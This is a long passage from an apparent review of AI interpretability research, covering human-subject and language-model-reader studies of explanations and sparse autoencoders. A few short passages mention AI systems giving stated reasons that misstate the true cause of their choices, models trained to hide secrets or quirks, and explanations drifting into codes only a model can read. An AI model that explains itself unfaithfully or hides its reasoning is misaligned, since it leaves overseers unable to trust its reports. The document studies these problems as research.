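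Li and colleagues argue that researchers should judge an interpretation partly by how well it predicts behaviour on unseen inputs, even if it doesn't describe the mechanism. Their results support this for inputs but not for interventions, since someone who thought the switching heads implemented nesting would have wrongly predicted the effect of removing them. Li and colleagues could also train hundreds of similar networks, and they knew the candidate rules beforehand, so the forecast only had to choose between those rules. Both advantages are rare in practice, and they expect the method to be harder to apply to larger models.

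### Stating the questions in advance

In 2009, researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had run so many comparisons that some came out positive by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from AI, where several popular methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters.

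The paper's remedy is to treat an explanation as a surrogate model, a simpler model that stands in for the system on a stated set of queries. Its error is

$$L_\mu(e)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[D\big(q(\mathfrak C),\,S_e(q)\big)\big]$$

Here μ is the distribution of queries, q(𝔠) is the system's true answer to query q, S_e(q) is the answer explanation e gives, and D measures how far apart these two answers are. The best explanation is the one with the smallest average error among those the researcher allows. A query can be about an ordinary input or about an intervention, such as forcing one unit to a certain value.

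Most of the paper's terms have a counterpart in the formula for transparency. The distribution μ corresponds to the question set, the class of allowed explanations to the language, and D to the measure of error. The paper's framework has no reader, because the explanation yields its own answers, and it excludes studies of what people understand. Length appears only as one possible reason to restrict the allowed explanations.

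The framework shows when the evidence doesn't favor one explanation over another. The counting and flipping explanations of the parity network both have zero error on the 256 ordinary inputs. Deleting queries can never break such a tie, but adding one about unit 3 does. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, ties of this kind are a deeper problem than chance findings, because networks often have several redundant routes to the same output. Either explanation is enough for a reader who only wants to predict the outputs, but the tie matters if the reader also draws conclusions about the mechanism.

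Researchers could still pick the questions that favour their own explanation. The paper doesn't try to prevent this, but asks them to state which questions they chose, so that others can see the assumptions behind the choice. It also recommends running the same method on randomised copies of the network. If the real network gives a better result than all of 20 such copies, the chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 21, just under 5 per cent.

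### A stated reason and a report of a search

A commenter on Filan's post imagined a chess game between a person and a minimax program. The person explains that they moved their queen into enemy territory because they saw no route to checkmate but wanted to be more aggressive, and that they plan to bring a bishop in next. The program's explanation for moving its rook is that it analysed 918,912 moves and countermoves and found that this one had the smallest possible loss under its scoring system. The commenter asked which kind of transparency helps more in finding a player's mistakes.

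Filan thought the person's answer was better for finding chess mistakes and would help a coach give advice, while the program's answer was better for finding mistakes in how the program chooses moves. The program's answer also applies to every position, is less likely to be made up after the fact, and suggests an obvious improvement, which is to search further ahead.

The two answers suit different sets of questions. The person's answer lets an opponent predict the next move or two, with a good chance of being wrong, and gives little idea of how the person would play another game. The program's answer covers every game it will play, but an opponent without a computer can't use it to predict the next move. The example came from a similar disagreement about AI. The commenter worried most about a system deceiving people after an unusual input, and hoped explanations of particular decisions would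 catch such cases as they arose. Filan wanted to know, before a system went into use, how it would behave in situations nobody could simulate.

### Systems that one has to run

Some critics of interpretability research doubt that anyone can know in advance what an advanced AI will do. A system is computationally irreducible if the only way to learn what it will do is to let it run or to repeat all its steps. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without working through every day in between, but ecologists can't do the same for a forest. The critics expect a powerful AI interacting with a complicated world to be like the forest. If they are right, studying its individual circuits will take enormous effort and still not reveal what it will do in new situations.

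This is an argument from analogy, and nobody has shown that large neural networks lack shortcuts in general. Even where it holds, a reader may still be able to make coarser predictions. Physicists can't follow each molecule of a gas, but they can predict its pressure. Similarly, the random table is opaque to a reader who must predict individual answers, but transparent to one who must predict only roughly how many are ones. Knowing only that the answers came from coin tosses, that reader can predict that 100 different inputs will produce between 40 and 60 ones, and will be right about 96 per cent of the time.

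The critics accept this reply but stress that such predictions are limited. Knowing the share of ones in the table doesn't help someone who depends on one particular row, and a forecast of how an AI system usually behaves may not cover the rare input that matters. But some general predictions are exact. We can tell without running the minimax program that it will never make an illegal move, and that it will choose a move that forces checkmate if there is one within the depth it searches.

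## Experiments with human readers

Researchers who can't test people often use size as a stand-in for interpretability. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, using proxies such as the size of a decision tree or the number of terms in a formula. The definition of transparency similarly assumes that length is a good measure. Experiments can test this assumption by varying a description and timing the people who use it. They can also test whether explanations help people predict a model by comparing people who have an explanation with people who don't.

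### Learning a rule from examples

The best evidence that length matters comes from psychology. In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, Feldman (2000) asked 215 people to learn imaginary species of amoeba. The amoebas differed in three or four features, such as whether their nuclei were large or small and dark or light. People saw all the members and non-members of a species on one screen for 10 to 20 seconds, then sorted the same amoebas from memory.

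Feldman measured each species by its Boolean complexity, the number of times features appear in the shortest formula that describes it using "and", "or" and "not". "Large and dark, or large and light" shortens to "large", so its complexity is 1. "Large and dark, or small and light" has no shorter form, so its complexity is 4. Across 41 kinds of species, people made more mistakes when the shortest formula was longer.

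Six of these kinds have three features and four members each. Psychologists had known since 1961 that people find one of the six easy, another harder, three others harder still and about equally difficult, and the last hardest. The shortest formulas Feldman could find for them have lengths 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which rank them in the same order.

People did better when the smaller group of amoebas was labelled the species and the larger group the non-members than when the labels were swapped. Length can't explain this difference, because swapping the labels doesn't change the length of the shortest formula. Length and labelling together explain about half of the variation in people's scores.

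The hardest of the six kinds is the parity rule for three inputs. Writing it with "and", "or" and "not" takes 10 mentions of a feature, only two fewer than listing its four members. Feldman's volunteers never saw the one-sentence English version and had to find the pattern in 20 seconds. The experiment therefore shows that people struggle to discover rules that are long when written with "and", "or" and "not", but not that they would struggle to apply such a rule once somebody had explained it.

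Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, called Feldman's finding important but limited to a narrow domain, and asked how far it would extend. Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, extended it slightly to regular and irregular categories defined on two dimensions, and found that description length in the MDL sense gave a good account of how well people learned them.

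### Using a rule that someone has written down

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, gave people rules and measured how long they took to use them. The rules concerned what aliens like to eat or which medicines they need, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. One rule might be that a calm alien wants dairy or vegetables. Participants had to choose something that fitted the rules, check whether a suggestion fitted them, or decide whether a change in the alien's circumstances would change the result of that check. Lage and colleagues recruited 150 people for each of six experiments and kept the 52 to 70 in each who did well enough on the practice questions.

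They varied the number and length of the lines, the number of new concepts, and how often the same condition appeared. The table shows roughly how many seconds each change added to the time readers took to answer correctly, calculated from the rates they report.

| Change to the rules | Food | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| 10 lines instead of 2 | 8 | 9 |
| 5 items in each conclusion instead of 2 | 5 | 7 |
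| 5 new concepts instead of 1 | 24 | 24 |
| Concepts defined separately instead of written out in place | 8 | 13 |
| Each condition appearing 5 times instead of 2 | 3 | 6 |

Readers took longer to use longer rules, though the effect of adding lines was statistically significant in only one of the two settings. Repeating conditions had no significant effect in either. Adding new concepts had a much larger effect, which was significant in both. Four more concepts added almost three times as much time as eight more lines.

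The difference is probably due partly to how Lage and colleagues built the questions. Readers could quickly scan extra lines for the ones that applied, but they needed every new concept to reach the answer. A line that a reader could skip added about one second, and a concept that the reader had to work through added about six. So the difference may depend less on whether lines or concepts are added than on how much of the text a reader has to process.

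The result for definitions is harder to reconcile with a measure based on bits. Naming a recurring idea and defining it once can shorten a description. Lage and colleagues expected this to also make the rules faster to use, but people were slower than when the rules spelled out the idea each time. The researchers suggest that the separate definitions made the rules harder to scan.

None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so they spent more time on the harder versions. All the versions would therefore count as about equally good explanations if the time limit were generous. If it were tight, participants would fail first on the versions with many new concepts, whether or not those were the longest.

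### Counting steps

If the amount of processing matters more than length, one could count the steps a reader must carry out. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) did this in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, which tested Lipton's simulatability. They asked 1,000 people to work out the outputs of three models by hand, and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an attention check and said they had really tried. The models were a decision tree, a logistic regression (which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability) and a small neural network. The worksheets for the last two spelled out every multiplication and addition. The researchers then changed one input slightly and asked for the new output, without giving people space to redo the calculation.

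| Model | Correct on the original input | Correct on the changed input | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Half of the right answers were "yes", so somebody guessing would score about 50 per cent on either input. The 54 per cent for the neural network is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Even the 60 per cent would mean that only about a fifth of people worked through the network correctly, if everyone who made a mistake still had an even chance of the right answer.

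People took longer as the number of operations rose, and some needed more than half an hour for a network. Accuracy fell clearly with the number of operations only for decision trees. Slack and colleagues tested a narrower range of operation counts for the other two models, and some participants may not have understood those tasks. People consistently failed on the largest networks, which took more than 100 operations. No other model in the study was that large, so the failures could have come from the number of operations or from something about networks.

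Step counts, such as path lengths in a decision tree, measure the work of following an explanation rather than its length. In one tree from the study, an input that reaches its answer after 5 questions takes 17 operations and one that needs 10 questions takes 32, although the description of the tree is the same for both. Software engineers use similar counts for programs. Cyclomatic complexity, for example, is the number of independent paths through a program, not the number of characters in its code.

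### Two features or eight

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested the effect of explanation length on a more familiar task, in four experiments with 3,800 people. Their model estimated New York apartment prices. One version used two features and was short enough to memorise: $350,000 for each bathroom, plus $1,000 for each square foot, minus $260,000. The other kept the bathroom and square-foot terms and added six more, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some people saw the formula and others saw only the model's outputs. After ten examples, they had to predict the model's price estimates for new apartments.

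In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model most accurately, while those who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, behind even people who saw no formula. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, gave the same result.

The eight-feature formula was exact, so people could have predicted the model perfectly by doing the arithmetic. Most apparently weren't willing to, and the extra numbers hindered them. Raising the length limit never rules out a good explanation, but lengthening a particular explanation can easily make it worse.

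The experiment also shows why a system should be distinguished from its published description. The two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same prices, to the nearest $100,000, for the ten ordinary test apartments. For those questions and that tolerance, the two-feature formula is a sufficient explanation of both models, so they are equally transparent. People who saw the longer formula did worse because they were given a poor explanation of the model when a good one existed.

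Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also tested whether people would notice when the model was wrong. They invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model values it at about $1.5 million because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms the apartment has. They then asked people to estimate the price themselves.

In the first two experiments, people who had seen a formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who hadn't. This did not happen in the third, in which 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw any model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that a screen full of numbers had distracted people from the apartment's odd mixture of rooms. The effect returned in the fourth experiment, with 800 people, but largely disappeared when a message warned people that the apartment was unusual.

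Somebody can predict a system's output well without noticing that the output is wrong, so a transparent system isn't necessarily easy to oversee. For example, a reader who knows a model's two-feature formula can work out that it will predict a price of $1.5 million, and still not ask whether anybody would pay that much.

### Measuring what an explanation adds

The fairest measure of how much an explanation helps is the gain in accuracy over having no explanation:

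$$\text{gain}(e)=\mathrm{acc}_Q(R,e,t)-\mathrm{acc}_Q(R,\varnothing,t)$$

Here acc is the share of correct predictions, and ∅ means the reader gets no explanation. If readers are right 60 per cent of the time without an explanation and 70 per cent with one, the gain is 10 percentage points.

The gain measures how much a particular explanation helps readers, not how transparent the system is. A system that always answers "yes" is as transparent as a system can be, but no explanation of it will produce much of a gain, because anyone who has seen a few of its outputs can already predict it. A small gain indicates a problem only if readers predicted the system poorly without the explanation. Even then, it shows that this explanation failed, and a better one may exist.

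The gain is hard to measure fairly because many explanations reveal the model's prediction, as Hase and Bansal (2020) point out in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. One popular method, LIME, approximates a model near a single input with a weighted sum of a few features. Its output includes the model's predicted probability, so a reader can copy the prediction for that input. Hase and Bansal therefore explained some inputs and tested people on others.

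Readers can also guess well without knowing anything about the model. One of Hase and Bansal's models judged whether movie reviews were positive and was right about 81 per cent of the time, so a reader who ignored the model and judged every review correctly would predict its answers equally often. To prevent this, they chose test cases so that the model was wrong on half of them. They also required readers to answer every question, because if readers could skip some, an explanation that covers only a few cases could look good.

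Another way to stop readers copying the answer is to take the explanations away before the test, as *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) did. Readers then have to work out a general rule and remember it. This is stricter than the definition, which lets them keep the explanation in front of them. Hase and Bansal also hid the examples in one of their tests, and some participants complained that they couldn't remember what they had learned. An explanation that does badly in such a test might still help people predict the system if they could look at it.

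### How much explanations have helped

Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 predictions from 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of the movie-review model and of another model that classified people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples and predicted the model's output on new cases, then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input with the model's output and predicted the output for a changed version of the input, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

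Besides LIME, Hase and Bansal tried four kinds of explanation. Anchor gives a rule, and inputs that satisfy it nearly always get the same output. The decision-boundary method shows a series of small edits that would flip the output. The prototype method shows a similar known case, and the composite method combines all the others.

Without explanations, students were right about 63 per cent of the time on reviews and 71 per cent on incomes. LIME raised their accuracy on incomes by 11 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 2 to 20. Prototypes raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by about 10 points, with an interval from 1 to 18. Hase and Bansal give 20 estimates because they group the same predictions by type of data and again by type of test. Only the two gains above are statistically significant, and about one of the 20 estimates would be significant by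 chance even if no method worked. Everyone did the round without explanations first, so practice may account for part of the gains.

The composite explanation contained the most information but produced no clear gain in accuracy. The increase was 4 points on reviews and almost zero on incomes. Adding material to an explanation doesn't help if readers can't tell which part of it bears on the question. In one case, Anchor attributed a positive verdict on a film review to the single word "bittersweet". The students then had to predict the verdict on a version with "teary" in its place. The rule no longer applied, so it didn't help them predict the new verdict, and none of the methods improved students' accuracy on this question.

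Colin and colleagues ran a larger study, with 1,150 people recruited online. They tested each kind of explanation on a separate group, which rules out practice effects. The explanations were heat maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that influenced a classifier. They report accuracy with explanations divided by accuracy without them. This ratio is hard to compare between tasks, because it can't exceed 1.25 if people already score 80 per cent without explanations. The table therefore gives the scores themselves, averaged over three rounds of testing.

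| Task | Without heat maps | With the best heat maps | Gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62% | 82% | 21 points | 1.34 |
| Types of leaf | 75% | 85% | 10 points | 1.13 |
| Photographs the classifier often got wrong | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 1.00 |

The first classifier had a simple flaw. It told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal, and people could predict its answers once they noticed this. In the task with photographs, half of which the classifier had got wrong, people did slightly worse with most of the heat maps than with none. One control group, whose maps contained no information about the classifier, did no better than people without maps, so having something to look at wasn't enough to improve predictions.

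Heat maps helped most where the classifier followed a rule that can be stated in one sentence, which fits the definition well. But the tasks also differed in other ways, and three tasks are too few to establish a trend. More direct support comes from Colin and colleagues' finding that measures of how complex a heat map looked, or how hard it was to tell what it pointed to, predicted its failures better than the standard measures of faithfulness did. The standard measures are based on how far the classifier's score drops when the highlighted pixels are hidden, and don't involve a reader.

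### Confidence without accuracy

Asking people whether an explanation helped them is less reliable than testing their predictions, though much easier. Hase and Bansal's students rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the model gave its answer. The combined explanations were among the best rated but produced no clear gain in the students' predictions. On reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with anything from a 3-point fall to a 5-point rise in accuracy, so the ratings were a poor guide to whether an explanation helped. *Unifying VXAI* warns that people tend to trust a prediction more when it comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation closely.

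These studies used small classifiers, and separate algorithms produced most of the explanations. A chatbot can explain its own answers in plain English, which might help more. Hong and Roth (2026) tested this in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* with 28 volunteers and GPT-4, a language model from 2023 that newer ones have surpassed. GPT-4 answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and explained its answers. The volunteers predicted its answer to a related question, first without the explanation and then with it.

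After reading the explanations, the readers' accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, while their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a scale of 1 to 5. They were now close to certain on average, but still wrong more than a third of the time. With about 700 predictions in each round, a gain of two points could well be due to chance, and Hong and Roth acknowledge that their sample is small for detecting small effects. They conclude that explanations help people anticipate the model, but their results support this only weakly for human readers.

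The results also depended on how Hong and Roth had changed the original question. When they changed only a word like "all" to "some", people were right 82 per cent of the time without an explanation, mostly because they assumed the model would give the same answer. That left little room for improvement. When the new question reversed an assumption behind the old one, people scored 36 per cent without an explanation and 40 per cent with it, both below chance. The explanations often left out the condition that had changed.

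The volunteers' written reasons suggest why their confidence exceeded their accuracy. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that the model also applied to the new question. At other times, a vivid but irrelevant detail misled people. One volunteer took an explanation comparing mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs as a sign of what the model would say about police officers. Hong and Roth describe such cases in which people changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

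Hong and Roth's study extends the older pattern to language models that explain themselves, but it can't show how well the explanations of newer models work. Larger tests would be expensive. If separate groups of readers are right about 61 per cent of the time, reducing the margin of error on a gain in accuracy to two percentage points takes roughly 4,600 predictions with the explanation and as many without. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) notes that human tests are hard to run on this scale. Some researchers now use language models as the readers instead.

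## Language models as stand-ins for the human reader

Language models are cheap and fast enough to make much larger tests possible. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had five models predict the answers of 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions (some models were in both groups). The five models made 1.26 million predictions in total, with and without explanations, compared with 2,166 by Hase and Bansal's students.

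Tests with model readers are also easier to repeat, because another team can run the same model on the same questions. A model can predict each answer first without the explanation and then with it, keeping no memory of the first attempt, so practice can't inflate the gain as it may have for the students. But transparency depends on what a person can predict, so these scores are evidence about transparency only if the model learns roughly what a person would from the same text.

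### How the scoring works

A typical test has five steps:

1. The model under study gives an answer y to a question x, and the model or some other method writes an explanation e.
2. The researchers choose a related question x′ and record the model's real answer to it.
3. A second model, the reader, sees x, y and x′ and predicts the answer to x′.
4. The reader predicts it again, this time with e as well.
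5. The researchers compare the accuracy of the two sets of predictions.

If P is the reader, the two predictions are, in the notation of *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) slightly simplified,

$$\hat y'_1=P(x,y,x'),\qquad \hat y'_2=P(x,y,e,x')$$

For example, a model might diagnose heart disease in one patient but not in another who differs only in age. If its explanation of the first diagnosis mentions age, a reader is more likely to predict its answer for the second patient.

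Researchers developed the method in 2023. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe in a sentence what activates a given unit of GPT-2, an older language model. GPT-4 then used the sentence to predict the unit's activity on other text, and the sentence was scored by how closely the predictions followed the real activity. Chen and colleagues coined the term "counterfactual simulatability" for tests that use variants of the original question, and applied the idea to models' explanations of their own answers. They measured accuracy only with the explanations, so their scores don't show how much the explanations helped. Mills and colleagues included a no-explanation baseline in ALMANACS, a benchmark with GPT-4 as the reader, and found that none of the explanation methods they tested beat it on average.

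### Explanations that models give of themselves

Mayne and colleagues took their questions from tables of data about patients, employees, bank customers and moral dilemmas. Each pair of questions differed in at most two features. They divided the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible:

$$\frac{\mathrm{acc}_{\text{with}}-\mathrm{acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\mathrm{acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

A reader whose prediction accuracy rises from 80 to 86 per cent has closed 30 per cent of the gap to perfect prediction. Explanations from all 18 models helped, closing 11 to 37 per cent of the gap and raising accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points. They helped least on moral dilemmas (6 per cent of the gap) and most on diabetes (43 per cent).

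No explanation could close the whole gap, because a language model may answer the same question differently when asked again. For this reason, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects to tests that treat a single run as decisive. Mayne and colleagues measured this variation by asking two of the models the same questions many times. Always predicting each model's most likely answer would have closed 78 per cent of the gap for one model and 91 per cent for the other. The explanations closed about 35 per cent for both, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

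All five readers made wrong predictions after reading between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, on the principle of not taking active measures, but it did swerve when the men and women changed places.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family, such as GPT-5 or Claude 4.5, that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations closed 30 to 36 per cent of the gap, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for the substitutes. Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack. But about nine tenths of the benefit remained when the explanation came from a model with no access to the one it was explaining, possibly because these models answer such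 questions for similar reasons.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested strange behaviour they found by running models on real users' prompts. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, misdescribed the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs a and b. A reader saw the original exchange and had to judge whether a change like this would make a large difference.

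Here the models' own explanations didn't help any of five readers. Karvonen and colleagues then trained the models on explanations backed by experiments. The new explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong. Mayne and colleagues may have got a different result because a diagnosis based on a list of features is probably easier to explain than an odd mistake.

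A model's written reasoning can also give the wrong cause for its choice. Asked to choose two shows from a list of 14, one model always included *Phineas and Ferb* when it was listed first, and gave the show's popularity as the reason. When the show was listed last, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 attempts. A reader who believed the stated reason would not have predicted this change.

### Descriptions of a model's internal activity

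Other explanations come from a model's activations, the numbers its units output as it processes a text. Karvonen and colleagues gave readers three tools for studying them. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in free text. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into features with short labels. Readers couldn't change the prompt or the activations, because that would have let them run the experiment instead of predicting its result.

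The table shows the chance that a reader rated a true claim about a change as more likely than a false one, over 1,294 claims about Gemma 3. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| What the reader had | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exchange only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
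| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped any of the readers, and two made Gemini clearly worse. The free-text descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that the first caused the second for only 0.6 per cent of the true claims. They also misled a reader when Gemma copied "xqc" from an unrelated setting in the prompt and used it as the name of a streaming channel. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the reader wrongly concluded that changing the setting would make no difference.

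The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests, where researchers trained a model to hide a secret or a quirk. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that an implanted quirk is easier to spot because it appears in the activations but not in the prompt.

Some apparent successes in explaining activations don't require access to them. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, studied methods in which one model answers questions about another's activations. A typical question asks for the currency of a country mentioned in the text. The better of two methods was right 64 per cent of the time with Llama 3 and 61 per cent with Ministral. The same models scored 64 and 68 per cent when given only the original text and the question.

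Li and colleagues then trained a model on facts about invented people, with invented countries and foods, which the describer couldn't know. The describer's accuracy fell to zero. After training on facts of the same kind, it got between 15 and 47 per cent right, depending on the method and the question. But it did about as well when reading the activations of a model that had never learned the facts, so it can't have been reporting what that model knew. (Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some of its correct answers were probably lucky guesses.)

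### Readers that know too much

A reader can also predict a system well without using its explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* tested how well language models could predict the output of text classifiers, such as one that infers a person's occupation from a short biography. The classifier was wrong on half of the test cases, so a reader who always gave the true answer would score 50 per cent. On several datasets, the language models scored above 70 per cent knowing only the task and the names of the categories, so they must have predicted at least 40 per cent of the classifier's mistakes.

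Language models may make similar mistakes because they learn from similar text. Or the cases may have been ambiguous, in which case people might have made the same mistakes. The study had no human readers, so its results can't distinguish these possibilities.

Adding explanations changed few predictions, and the content of the explanations seemed to matter little. One explanation associated "dentist" with words like "teeth" and "dentistry". Another associated it with "professor" and "scholarship", and presented these as evidence against the category. Readers scored 71 per cent with either explanation.

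One remedy is to replace the category names with labels such as "Class 0", so that the reader has to learn from the explanations. But with these labels, an explanation that only revealed that Class 0 meant "surgeon" beat every real method in the study, even though it contained no information about how the classifier behaves.

When a language model stands in for the human reader, its prior knowledge reduces how much it gains from an explanation. That knowledge also shortens the explanation it needs, perhaps to nothing, so the system looks transparent. This result is fair if people have the same knowledge, as they do about film reviews, but if only the model has it, the system looks more transparent than it is to people.

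### Model readers and people compared

In Hong and Roth's study, GPT-4's explanations raised the accuracy of 28 volunteers from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. The study also tested two language models as readers. Explanations raised accuracy by about 31 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 15 for the stronger GPT-4.1. However, the models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while the volunteers had to choose.

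The models gained mostly because they declined fewer questions when they had an explanation. On GPT-4's explanations, the only ones the volunteers saw, GPT-4.1 attempted about 65 per cent of questions without an explanation and 82 per cent with one. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 84 to 87 per cent. If it had guessed on the questions it declined and got half of them right, its gain would have been about 8 points instead of 17. The volunteers gained 2 points, with a margin of error of about 5, so the explanations probably did help the model more, but the difference is much smaller than in the published figures.

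The models were also poor at predicting individual volunteers' answers. The weaker model matched about 60 per cent of them and the stronger 57 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for random guessing.

Model readers could still be useful if explanations helped them on the same types of question as people. Hong and Roth's results aren't encouraging here either, because the volunteers gained most (6 points) on questions with added background facts, where GPT-4.1 gained least (between 1 and 2 points). But with 100 human answers per type of question, the differences in the volunteers' gains could be due to chance.

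*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) justifies using models as readers by citing a positive correlation between their scores and people's judgements of how useful explanations are. This correlation isn't enough to show that the explanations help people predict, since Hase and Bansal found that people's ratings of explanations were a poor guide to whether the explanations helped them predict. The model readers are also very unlike people, because they have the same architecture as the model they predict.

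### Explanations only a model can use

A model may also be able to use text that no person could follow, such as a dense private code or a long list of numbers, though this difference hasn't been tested directly. Such text becomes more likely if developers train explanations to score well with a model reader, as *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes. Anybody could use the paper's example of an easy explanation, which is that a model refuses a request if and only if it contains the word "bomb". But if training rewards only the reader's accuracy, nothing keeps explanations in that form. A compact code could then make a system look more transparent than it is to people, who would need a longer explanation in ordinary English.

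Models can also handle much longer explanations than people can. A person reading 250 words a minute needs about 67 hours to read a million words, and then has to remember them. If a system's only adequate explanation is that long, a model may be able to predict the system when a person with a day to study it can't.

One safe way to use language models as readers is to search with them for short explanations and then test the best ones on people. The search may miss explanations that suit people but not models.

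### A trusted model as a go-between

Suppose a language model reads the million words and answers a person's questions about the system. Whether this makes the system transparent to the person depends on when they can ask. If they can ask "What will it do with this input?" during the test, the model makes the predictions and the person only has to repeat them. The system is then transparent to the model, which the person has to trust. If the person can ask questions only before the test and must then predict the system alone, the model's answers count as an explanation like any other, and their total length measures transparency.

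Filan's condition for trusting such an assistant was that both the method that makes a system transparent and the method that interprets the result be based on trusted algorithms. A machine learning system should do either job only if people have already made that system transparent and verified it. Otherwise, they would be using one opaque system to check another.

People could do this in stages, checking a simple assistant themselves, then using it to check a more complex one, and so on. The first assistant must be simple enough for people to understand without help, and mistakes can accumulate along the chain. If ten checks are each 99 per cent reliable and fail independently, all ten will be correct about 90 per cent of the time.

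None of the large language models used as readers in these studies is known to meet Filan's condition. This matters less in an experiment, where researchers compare every prediction with what the system did, than in cases where nobody can check the answer. Karvonen and colleagues point out that people most need tools for interpreting a model in those cases.

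## Counting the bits in an explanation of a neural network

Tests with readers show whether an explanation works, but few of them measure its length. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks often count the bits in a description, or train a computer to shorten it, without giving it to any readers. Each method encodes something different, so lengths from different methods can't be compared directly.

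### Encoding a network's activity

When GPT-2 processes a token (a word or a piece of a word), each layer passes on 768 numbers. Each of these numbers rarely corresponds to anything a person could name, because the network seems to represent more concepts than it has numbers and to spread each concept over many of them. Researchers call this superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the 768 numbers as a few active features from a long list, called a dictionary. Its encoder computes which features are active and how strongly. Its decoder stores a pattern of 768 numbers for each feature and adds up the patterns of the active ones to approximate the original numbers. People can label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

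Researchers usually judge such a dictionary by how few features it needs at a time. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, point out that this rewards absurdly large dictionaries. With a separate entry for every text in the dataset, one active feature is always enough, but the dictionary is then only a list of examples. They count bits instead. They imagine sending the network's activity to a friend, up to an agreed error. The sender transmits the decoder once, and then the active features for each token, which takes at most about

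$$L_0\,(B+\log_2 D)$$

bits per token. Here L₀ is the number of active features, D is the size of the dictionary, and B is the number of bits used for each feature's strength. A larger dictionary usually allows fewer active features, but naming each one takes more bits.

The table applies this to GPT-2, with 7 bits for each value.

| Encoding | Values sent | Bits to name each | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
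| Original activity | 768 | 0 | 5,376 |
| Sparse autoencoder with 25,000 features | 65 | 14.6 | 1,405 |
| One entry for every possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | 1,999 | 2,006 |

The paper gives 13,993 bits for the last row because it multiplies 7 by 1,999, where its formula adds them. With this corrected, the autoencoder still has the shortest code, but by a much smaller margin. As Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison also favours the autoencoder, which recovers only 93 per cent of the variation in the activity, while the other two encodings lose nothing.

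These figures leave out the decoder, whose share of the total shrinks as the number of tokens grows. The decoder has 25,000 × 768 = 19.2 million numbers, or about 154 million bits at 8 bits each. The autoencoder saves 3,971 bits per token, so it takes about 39,000 tokens to offset the decoder's length. A computer can process this many tokens easily. A person would need a label for each feature instead of the decoder's numbers, and these labels, like any glossary, count towards the explanation's length. At 50 characters each, 25,000 labels come to 1.25 million characters, nearly three novels.

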